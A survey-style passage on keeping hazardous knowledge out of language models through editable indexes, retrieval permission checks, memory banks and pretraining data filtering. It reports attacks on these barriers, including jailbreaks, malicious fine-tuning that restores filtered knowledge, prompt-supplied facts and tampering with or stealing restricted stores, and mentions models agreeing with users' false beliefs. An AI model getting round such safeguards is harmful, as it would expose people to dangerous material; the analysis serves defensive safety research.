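| Co-LMLM, index off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Trained on web pages too: ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
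| Co-LMLM, index off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia articles was 14.0 for the ordinary Wikipedia model and 10.5 for Co-LMLM. Feldman and colleagues note that the Co-LMLM figure is somewhat optimistic, because it ignores the chance that the model fails to look up a fact at the right moment. The ranking was the same under a deliberately pessimistic version of the measure.

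They also note that a SimpleQA score of 21.7 is in line with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. SimpleQA was designed to measure what a model can recall from its weights, but the small model can look facts up in an index, which the other models don't have. The score is good evidence for the index, but we can infer little from it about the small model's other abilities.

The evidence on language understanding is better than in the earlier paper. When the training data included the web pages, Co-LMLM scored 55.1 on the same five tests and the ordinary model scored 55.0, both far above guessing. With Wikipedia alone, Co-LMLM scored slightly lower than the ordinary model, at 40.6 against 41.8. Feldman and colleagues also repeated the TOFU experiment with Co-LMLM and again got a p-value above 0.05, with no loss of general performance.

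With the index off, Co-LMLM answered almost none of the SimpleQA questions and about half as many TriviaQA questions as the ordinary model trained on the same web pages, so the training had kept many specific facts out of the weights. Its biographies are evidence against this, because even without the index they scored higher than the ordinary model's on FactScore, which measures the share of statements that are true. A model can score well by making vague statements, but Feldman and colleagues do not test whether this explains the result.

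Deletion works slightly differently in Co-LMLM. If no remaining entry reaches a similarity of 0.7, the software inserts nothing and the model answers from its weights, but if another entry is close enough, the model gets that one. When Feldman and colleagues asked who wrote *Rage*, expecting Jonathan Kellerman, the search returned Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with that title. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong, 32 of them because the search returned the wrong material. In another 12, the model never requested the right fact. Ordinary users would therefore get many wrong answers even if nobody had deleted anything.

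### What gets past the annotator

Masking works only on facts that the annotator marks. If the annotator misses a fact, the model learns it from the text as usual. To see how often this happens, Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the opening passages of 25 Wikipedia articles held out from training. It checked the annotations against their guidelines and looked for unannotated facts. Feldman and colleagues also examined several of the articles themselves.

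The annotator missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If it missed facts at the same rate throughout Wikipedia, it left about 6 million mentions unmarked, compared with the 240 million entries in the index. A model of this size would not memorize all of them, since it needs to see most facts repeatedly. But a well-known fact appears in many articles, and each one gives the annotator another chance to miss it. If misses are independent, a fact that appears 50 times has about a 73% chance of being left unmarked at least once.

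The annotator can also leak facts through the questions it writes. The article on Arun Kumar Sharma mentions his appointment as an assistant lecturer before it mentions that he became a reader, a senior academic post. For the earlier fact, the annotator wrote, "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?" This question reveals the later appointment during training. Feldman and colleagues found such leaks in about 2% of the annotations and say that the leaks put knowledge into the weights.

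The filter in the relational design leaves another gap in the barrier. It removed lookups that a model could not have predicted from the preceding text, so the annotator learned not to mark such facts for lookup. This makes sense for accuracy, because a model can't form a query until the text indicates what to look up. But it also means that the order of information in a sentence can determine whether a fact ends up in the database or in the weights.

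The annotator misses 2.6% of facts, which is a good result for most purposes, but a safety team would want to know which facts it misses. Nobody has measured whether it does better or worse on chemistry or virology than on biographies. Even with a perfect annotator, the model could still infer some facts from others it has learned.

### What the rules leave in the weights on purpose

Feldman and colleagues published the instructions they gave to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model that marked their first examples. They told Gemini to mark what someone might type into a search engine, such as names, dates, places, quantities and what a named system does, but not common knowledge, dictionary definitions or anything a reader could work out. In a sample text on linear algebra, the only phrase to mark is the name of a related field, "Functional Analysis". The mathematics stays in the training text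 for the limited memory model to learn.

These rules suit an encyclopedia better than a safety barrier, as a recipe shows. Suppose a baker writes, "Let the dough double in size, then bake it for 40 minutes, because a dense loaf needs longer." The annotator might mark "40 minutes" but would probably leave the order of the steps, the sign that the dough is ready and the reason for the baking time, which are most of what a beginner needs. Instructions for a dangerous process have the same form. Deleting the database entry would remove a number, which an attacker could find by trial and error if the model still explained the method.

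Zhao and colleagues say that their database covers only entity-level facts and that they do not yet know what format would suit anything more complex. Passages in Co-LMLM's index can hold more than such facts, but its annotator aims for the shortest span that answers a question. Both designs also depend on know-how remaining in the weights, because the model needs it to write, reason and decide what to look up. Ruis and colleagues found that models draw such skills from many documents, so marking more spans may not be enough to remove them.

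Neither paper tests this approach on dangerous material. Their benchmarks cover biographies, trivia and fictional authors, and they present deletion as a way to correct errors or comply with requests to remove personal data. They report no attempts to extract a deleted fact with a jailbreak and no malicious fine-tuning. The largest model in either paper that learned to use lookups has about a billion parameters, and the largest trained to use them from the start has 382 million.

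### Who may edit the database

Both papers describe editing as a simple operation and leave open who should be allowed to do it. A provider that ran the database on its own servers could give each group of users a different version, though neither team has built such a system. A vetted virologist would search the full index and an anonymous user would search one without the hazardous entries, while both used the same weights. This would resemble Anthropic's use of different classifiers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, except that an anonymous user could not retrieve the hazardous entries with any wording, because the index searched would not contain them.

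Withholding a whole subject would also affect harmless uses of it, because a model built to depend on its index has less knowledge of its own to use when entries are missing. Co-LMLM predicted general web pages poorly when Feldman and colleagues tested it with only the Wikipedia index. Adding the web entries reduced its perplexity well below that of an ordinary model of the same size that had trained on more than 40 times as much text.

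Operators need to control write access to the index as tightly as read access. Of the 45 errors in the PopQA sample, only one occurred because the model failed to use a correct passage it received. This suggests that the model would repeat a false passage as readily as a correct one, so anyone with write access could plant errors or restore deleted facts. The source links would help an operator trace such changes, unless the intruder could also alter the links.

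A restricted section would also be a target for theft. Hazardous knowledge in the weights of an ordinary model is hard to read without running the model, but the entries in these databases are plain text. Someone who copied the section reserved for virologists would have a searchable list of the facts the provider considered most dangerous. Deleting the entries would avoid this risk but would also make them unavailable to the virologists.

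An attacker could also paste the missing facts into the prompt. When Feldman and colleagues added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score rose from 21.7 to 27.8. The attacker must first find a document containing the facts, and may then need the model only to explain it.

Someone who stole the weights without the database would get a model that contains little information about specific people, places and dates. But the thief could build a new database. Feldman and colleagues present easy indexing as an advantage of Co-LMLM, since a developer only has to annotate a new collection of documents and run the model over it once, with no further training. They have released their code, models and annotations. An operator can correct a fact in minutes, and a thief with the right documents could restore one in the same way, probably with less effort than it takes to fine-tune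 an ordinary model.

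## Retrieval stores and memory banks added to models that already know

Limited memory models learn to use a database during training, which keeps many specific facts out of their weights. Most developers instead take a model that has already learned from a large part of the public web and attach a store of recent or private information. An operator can edit this store just as easily, but the model may be able to answer without it.

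### Passages added to the prompt

The most common design of this kind is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a museum sets up an assistant for visitors and staff. Software cuts the museum's documents into passages and computes a vector for each one. When someone asks a question, the software computes a vector for it, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds those passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer using the question, the passages and the knowledge stored in its weights.

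RAG leaves the model unchanged, so the museum can use a commercial model whose weights it cannot access. But the added passages do not always improve the answers. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on five sets of questions, giving them the five closest Wikipedia passages for each question. With the passages, the average score rose from 32.1 to 33.4 for Mistral-7B but fell from 33.2 to 30.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Retrieval also increased the wait for the first token from 32 to 135 milliseconds with a model of this size.

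### Permission checks on retrieval

The museum's store might hold both its opening hours and its alarm plan. A permission check limits each search to the documents that the person asking may read:

searchable documents = all documents whose access label permits the user's role.

A guard's question searches the alarm plan and a visitor's does not, however the visitor words it.

The check works only if ordinary software applies it before the model receives any text. If the museum gives the model every document and tells it to keep the alarm plan from visitors, the barrier is at output, where a jailbreak may defeat it. Software can also search everything and then remove forbidden passages from the results, but this can leave out useful passages. If four of the five closest passages come from the alarm plan, only one is added to the visitor's prompt, even if the store holds other useful ones.

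The search also has to use the visitor's permissions. An assistant often has its own account that can read every document, and if the software checks that account's permissions instead, the visitor can get information from every document too. Copies need the same protection as the original. A summary of the alarm plan, or a saved answer to a guard's earlier question, may reveal as much as the plan.

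### Stored memories about a user

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. Often the software adds all of these facts to the prompt. If a man who once mentioned his diabetes later asks for help with a job application, the assistant might mention the diabetes in it, and the employer will learn of it if he doesn't notice before sending it.

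*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sorting the list reduces such leaks. A language model assigned each memory to one of eleven areas of life, such as health, finance or employment, and the software listed the memories under these headings. In another version, the model could add its own headings, such as "family".

They tried this with seven models on *PersistBench* (2026), a set of test cases for long-term memory. In 200 of the cases, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life might affect the answer. In another 100, the model should use a memory. The table gives average failure rates. The leakage figures for the two sorted lists are approximate, calculated from the average reductions of 5.7 and 8.8 percentage points.

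| Memories in the prompt | Unrelated memories affect the answer | Helpful memories go unused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Sorted under fixed headings | about 50% | 24.4% |
| Sorted, with new headings allowed | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only those similar enough to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Sorting memories under new headings reduced leaks in all seven models without reducing useful personalization, but unrelated memories still affected nearly half the answers. Leaving memories out reduced leaks far more, but the models then failed to use most of the helpful ones. *PersistBench* also reports that filtering memories suppresses useful personalization. Another 200 cases tested whether a user's stored beliefs lead the model to agree with something false. The model agreed about 95% of the time with sorted lists and 96.5% with the plain list.

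The headings do not control access, because every memory stays in the prompt and the model can still reveal any of them. Hannoon and colleagues also note that the test cases contain at most about 16 memories, while a real assistant may collect hundreds.

### SILO: risky text in a removable datastore

A nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), a design from 2020, consults its store before every token. Each entry pairs the model's internal state at some point in a document with the token that came next. As the model writes, software finds the stored states closest to the current one and turns the tokens that followed them into a second set of probabilities. The final prediction mixes the two:

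P(next token) = λ × P(from the model) + (1 − λ) × P(from the neighbours).

Suppose the text so far, from a Harry Potter novel, ends with "a mass breakout from". The model gives "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, a probability of 0.01, but the neighbours give it 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.405.

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used this method to separate text by legal risk. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put copyrighted and private text only in a datastore, which the model consulted while writing. They compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text under copyright or other restrictions. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for four of the eight kinds of text, and the average across all eight.

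| Text | SILO, no datastore | With RAG | With kNN-LM | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Using a datastore with kNN-LM closed about 90% of the average performance gap between SILO and Pythia. The test conditions favoured retrieval because each datastore held the same kind of text as the test data. Both retrieval methods also made the model considerably slower.

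Min and colleagues then tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel when the datastore held the other six and when it held none of them. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no datastore at all. Deleting the novels removed about four-fifths of the datastore's benefit, and the remaining benefit presumably came from the other books in it.

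Deleted text cannot contribute to later predictions through the datastore. Deletion is especially effective in SILO because its developers also kept the risky text out of training. Most systems with a retrieval store do not exclude such text from training.

SILO sorts documents by licence, but documents rarely have a label showing whether they are dangerous. An old chemistry manual that explains how to make a poison can be free of copyright, and SILO's rules would then allow the model's weights to be trained on it. The model can also copy text from the datastore, so the operator needs some other safeguard against a document's release while it remains there.

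### Memory banks inside the network

Other designs build the store into the network. *ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a bank of one million entries that every layer can search. Each entry is a sequence of 16 tokens that people can read as text. By default, a fifth of the entries hold facts that stay fixed during training, while the rest change as the model learns patterns of language.

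Comparing a query with a million entries at every layer would take too long, so each entry has a key made of two halves, one from each of two lists of 1,000. The network compares the first half of the query with one list and the second half with the other, which takes 2,000 comparisons. It then combines the best matches into a shortlist and picks the closest entry.

Yu and colleagues tested the model on facts that were in the fixed entries but not in its training examples. It correctly completed 28.4% of them after training on 10,000 examples and 80.9% after 100,000, compared with 7.9% and 56.8% for an ordinary model with no bank. Since the ordinary model got more than half right without a bank, a model whose bank had been emptied might still recall or guess many of the facts. Yu and colleagues mention harmful material in training data as a reason to want an editable memory, but their experiments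 measure accuracy with the bank in place.

Engram, a much larger system from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, stores vectors instead of text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, explain that it takes the last two or three tokens at each point in the text and uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to turn them into row numbers in a table. The network reads the vectors in those rows. Because the same phrase can mean different things, a gate compares the result with the context:

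gate = σ(match between context and stored vector / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. A poor match brings the gate close to zero, so the stored vector has little effect.

An ordinary model may need about six layers to combine the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person, but Engram can look up such a phrase directly. Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in an Engram table. The table raised the score from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a reasoning test, from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, and only from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA's obscure ones. Cheng and colleagues think the lookups free the early layers for harder computation.

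An operator can keep the table on separate hardware. Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters from the graphics processor to the computer's ordinary memory, which slowed the model by less than 3%. But the table is a poor barrier against harmful outputs. Its rows depend on wording, so information about one toxin would be spread across the rows for every phrase that mentions it. Unrelated phrases can also share a row, and the rest of the network trains on the same documents as the table.

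### A gate that decides whether to trust a stored fact

Mixture-of-Memories stores its editable facts in a list of questions and answers outside the network. Lu and colleagues start from an existing model, leave its weights unchanged and add two networks trained on Wikipedia. A router sets how much the model and each network contribute to every token.

When a user asks something, software looks for the most similar question in the list. The search always returns an entry, even if the list contains nothing relevant, so a gate estimates the probability that the stored answer is correct:

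g = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + b).

Each x is a clue, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The system uses the stored answer if g reaches a threshold, which was 0.35 in most of the tests.

Suppose the museum's list contains the question "When does the museum open on Sundays?" with the answer "10 a.m." The table shows two questions for which this is the closest entry. All the numbers are invented, and b is −4.

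| Clue | Weight | "What time do you open on Sundays?" | "When did the museum first open?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the stored question | 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Lead over the next-best entry | 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Words in common | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Agreement among the closest entries' answers | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Model's own probability for the answer's first token | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Weighted sum, minus 4 | | 0.60 | −1.44 |
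| g | | 0.65 | 0.19 |

For the question about Sundays, the sum is 2.70 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 4.60. Subtracting 4 leaves 0.60, and σ(0.60) is about 0.65, so the gate accepts the entry. The system then gives each token of the stored answer 80% of the weight:

P("10") = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82.

No other token can score above 0.18, so a system that always picks the most probable token repeats the stored answer exactly. For the question about the museum's founding, g is below 0.35, so the gate rejects the entry. The model and its two added networks then answer without it.

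Lu and colleagues tested the gate on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they took 200 questions it had got wrong, stored the correct answers in an empty list, and asked the questions again. Mistral gave the stored answer 99.5% of the time and Llama 100%. They also asked 400 questions that the models had already answered correctly and whose answers were not in the list. A wrong match changed only one answer, the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, from 2017 to "May 11, 2018". They acknowledge that this experiment did not test reworded questions and that a larger list would make wrong matches more likely.

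The gate estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether the user should have it, so an accurate entry about a toxin could easily pass. Deleting the entry would not remove anything the two added networks had learned about the toxin.

Lu and colleagues also tried using the router to set the weight given to the list. The list then improved scores by only about 1 point, compared with about 8 points when it had its own gate. The router had trained while the list was empty or nearly empty, and had learned to give it little weight.

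### Models that ignore retrieved facts

A model may also fail to use a correct fact in its prompt. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, tested this by changing YAGO, a large database of general facts. They gave each of 400 entities, such as people and cities, the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might receive London's population and area. They then asked 1,072 questions whose correct answers came from the altered database.

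A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered 87.3% of questions correctly when the altered facts were in its prompt. It scored 77.8% on the best-known quarter of entities and 89.1% on the least known. Some of its wrong answers were the original facts, given from memory, and others were wrong in both versions. Crespin and colleagues note that the overall score depends on the prompt's wording, but they doubt that better wording would close the gap for famous entities.

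When an operator overwrites a dangerous passage in a RAG store with a harmless one, the model may still use the original information if it is well known.

Crespin and colleagues' method, KARLA, reduces this problem. They fine-tune an existing model to look up facts in a database while it writes, as a limited memory model does. KARLA answered 96.1% of the altered questions correctly, and at least 95.6% in every group, from the least known to the best known entities.

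### What remains when the store is empty

When KARLA's database has no matching entry, the software inserts a failed-lookup marker. During training, Crespin and colleagues replaced 10% of the successful results with this marker to teach the model to fall back on its weights. They also tested what happened when every lookup failed, as if the database were empty. The table gives the percentage of PopQA questions each model answered correctly.

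| Qwen3 model | Original model | KARLA with its database | KARLA with every lookup failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3 | 79.0 | 21.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.4 | 80.9 | 24.7 |
| 8 billion | 27.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 |

Without the database, each model scored within 1.4 points of the original. The questions were about obscure subjects, and the models' weights probably contain more about familiar ones. A barrier in an added store therefore protects only information that the weights don't already contain.

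The museum's alarm plan fits this condition, as do patient records and unpublished laboratory protocols. General advice on defeating a common type of alarm may not, nor may published virology, because a model could have learned either from the web. For material the model may already know, deleting documents from the store leaves the operator dependent on refusal training and classifiers. The failed-lookup marker could help a little, since software could stop the answer when the marker appears, but only if the model tried to look the fact up.

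Keeping the museum's confidential records in a store on a different machine from the weights may be enough to protect them if the model is stolen.

None of the experiments described here on SILO, ExplicitLM, Engram, Mixture-of-Memories or KARLA tested whether the design could withhold harmful content. They measured text prediction, factual accuracy, general ability and speed. Crespin and colleagues ran KARLA on a biomedical database of diseases, drugs and genes, but only to test whether it could find facts. The tests of user memories come closest to a safety test because they measure unwanted use of personal information, but they do not cover dangerous instructions. Resistance to jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning remains unmeasured for all of these designs.

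## Data filtering: leaving the knowledge out of training

Emptying an added store does not remove what the model learned in training. Data filtering prevents the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Developers find the documents on a dangerous subject, discard them and train a model from scratch on the rest. Removable memories aim for the same result without a new training run, so researchers judge them against filtered models. The TOFU benchmark makes this comparison using fictional authors. The standard is less reliable for real documents because every filter misses some hazardous text and discards some harmless text.

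### How a filter decides what to discard

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could make it safer to publish a model's weights. They wanted the model to know little of the biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their training text began with about 410 million web documents. A shorter final phase added more scientific papers and practice questions. The filter worked in three steps:

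1. A language model read about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk, and listed their technical terms. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms and picked out those that contained at least two.
3. A small classifier read the documents that the search had picked out and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted biology. The filter discarded those above a threshold.

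The "strong" filter skipped the third step and discarded everything the search picked out, 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase only, where it discarded 4.96% of documents. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The larger cost is the harmless text that goes with the rest. Two measures describe how well a filter works:

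precision = hazardous documents flagged / all documents flagged

recall = hazardous documents flagged / all hazardous documents.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98.2% of the hazardous documents, but only 44.0% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That second figure is probably lower on the real web, because hazardous documents are rarer there than in the test, where they made up more than a third. O'Brien and colleagues also built a lenient version of the filter that discarded a document only if the classifier's score reached 0.5, and it removed 0.94% of the web documents. The classifier therefore gave a score below 0.5, meaning probably harmless, to about nine in ten of the web documents that the strong filter discarded.

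Even with the classifier, the filter discarded some plainly harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned the coronavirus, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues chose to discard too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to make fewer of these mistakes.

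### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a small amount of the remaining text more than once to reach that total, so less training could not explain a lower score.

To measure the unwanted knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology close to weapons work but harmless in itself. A model that knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options and takes as its answer whichever of the four it assigns the highest probability.

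The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. The last column averages the MMLU score with the scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
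| Classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. With the options shown, the strong filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, and the weak filter removed half. The remaining lead may come from leftover knowledge or from skill at spotting plausible answers. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the filtered model scored lower simply because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions. Extra training on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each.

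General ability hardly changed. The higher averages for the weaker filters should not count for much, because most of the weak filter's gain comes from one reading test, on which the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. The unfiltered model was also weak in biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once it could answer half of the full WMDP-Bio set, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a model that starts with expert knowledge.

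### Training the knowledge back in

The researchers imitated an attacker who has the weights by fine-tuning each model on 24,453 biology papers about the test's subject. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards for published models had failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when an unwanted subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering when the answer options were visible and slightly worse when they were hidden. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio.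 A company that adapts a published model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

The attack still took far less computing than training did. It ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training each model took about 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes the cost of writing test questions, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

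The researchers also tried giving the model false knowledge in place of the missing facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added these versions to the final phase of training. The false papers slowed the attack slightly on one version of the test but often raised the model's score on the others. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

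### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

At about the same time, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported an experiment at Anthropic. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of classifying documents and compared all but one, a search for listed names, by F1. This score combines the two measures above and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier:

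F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 on the classifier test when it followed a written list of rules, but running it over the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, so the filter used the small model to flag documents and Claude to check them. A language model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on the unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which Claude had written, were too unlike real training text. A good score on a classifier test is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

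With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The model lost nothing significant in prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge. But it kept two-thirds of its lead on the weapons questions, so the result supports filtering more as a way to reduce knowledge than to remove it. Chen and colleagues could have set a stricter threshold, though this would have lost some harmless chemistry and biology. They left fine-tuning and prompting attacks for later work.

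### Hiding words instead of discarding documents

Some filters can only keep or remove whole documents. If an article about greenhouse farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, the developer must either discard the farming material or keep the medical sentence. Even a short fragment like this matters, because models can learn from them. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on English web pages that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and it could still produce basic French.

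Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give that case as a reason to filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried both masking and removing the medical tokens. In masking, the model reads a token but is not trained to predict it, much as a limited memory model reads the value from its database. In removal, a marker replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

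The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were discarded instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Both methods were more effective on larger models.

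Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results make document filtering look less robust than *Deep Ignorance* does. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to bring a model up to the level of an unfiltered one, and compared filtering with a leading unlearning method. For the largest model, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two experiments differ in subject, size and filter, so their results do not contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may not carry over to every document filter.

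### What a model does with questions it cannot answer

A filtered model may answer questions about the missing material with nonsense instead of "I don't know." One of Rathi and Radford's models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another answered a question about dry lips with a fluent list of serious diseases. The developer wants people seeking dangerous instructions to get nonsense, but patients with medical questions would get it too.

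Refusal training can turn these answers into refusals. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, a model filtered by removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. They think it could recognise medical questions without much knowledge of the subject because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filtered both could not easily train different behaviour for each.

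Filtering works less well against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. They present this as speculation, but it fits the contrast Ruis and colleagues found between facts and skills.

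### Entanglement

Filtering out whole documents removes harmless knowledge partly because one document can mix subjects. An article may cover both farming and food poisoning, although a reader could learn about either without the other. A filter that works on individual tokens can separate them. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models lost less knowledge of biology when tokens were hidden than when documents were discarded.

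Filtering is harder when dangerous and harmless knowledge are truly entangled, meaning that they rest on the same facts or skills. For example, a filter can remove explanations of a conjuring trick that uses a hidden magnet to make a coin vanish. But the trick relies on facts about magnets that are also part of school physics, and a model trained without those facts could not help with homework on magnetism.

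In the available measurements, filtering out a subject first causes mild damage in closely related subjects, and the damage grows as the filter gets stricter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, hiding medical tokens slightly lowered scores in biology but not in more distant subjects. Stricter filters made the smaller models worse at everything, although larger models recovered some of the loss by learning more from the remaining text. Chen and colleagues also found that performance in harmless chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively.

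These results are encouraging about separating neighbouring subjects, but they are weaker evidence about separating two uses of one subject. A biologist can explain how a cell divides without prescribing a drug. However, someone designing a vaccine may need many of the same facts about a virus as someone trying to make it more dangerous, and a filter that judges text by its subject can't keep those facts for one use and remove them for the other. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. No experiment described here has measured how many abilities are this entangled.

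Filters also select text by subject, while developers want to remove whatever makes a model capable of harm. Rathi and Radford point out that some passages may improve a model's ability in medicine without mentioning medicine. Finding such passages would require tracing how each one affects the finished model, which is much harder than recognising medical vocabulary.

### Three ways back

Suppose a developer has removed every explanation of the vanishing coin. The secret could still return by three routes:

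- **In the prompt.** A user copies the page from a magic book and asks the model to explain the difficult step.
- **By inference.** A catalogue lists a coin with a steel core, a tailor describes a jacket with a magnet in the cuff, and a reviewer notices that the magician always lowers one arm. No document explains the trick, but the model connects them.
- **By assembly.** The user asks which coins are magnetic, how a cuff can hide a small weight and where audiences look when a performer speaks, then combines the answers.

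O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply the same text without any effort from the user. Filtering removes facts but not the ability to read, and Merullo and colleagues' edited models could likewise still find a fact in a passage.

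Circuit breaking partly blocked this attack. A model with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

The best-known evidence that models can infer knowledge left out of their training data comes from *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and cities it already knew. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

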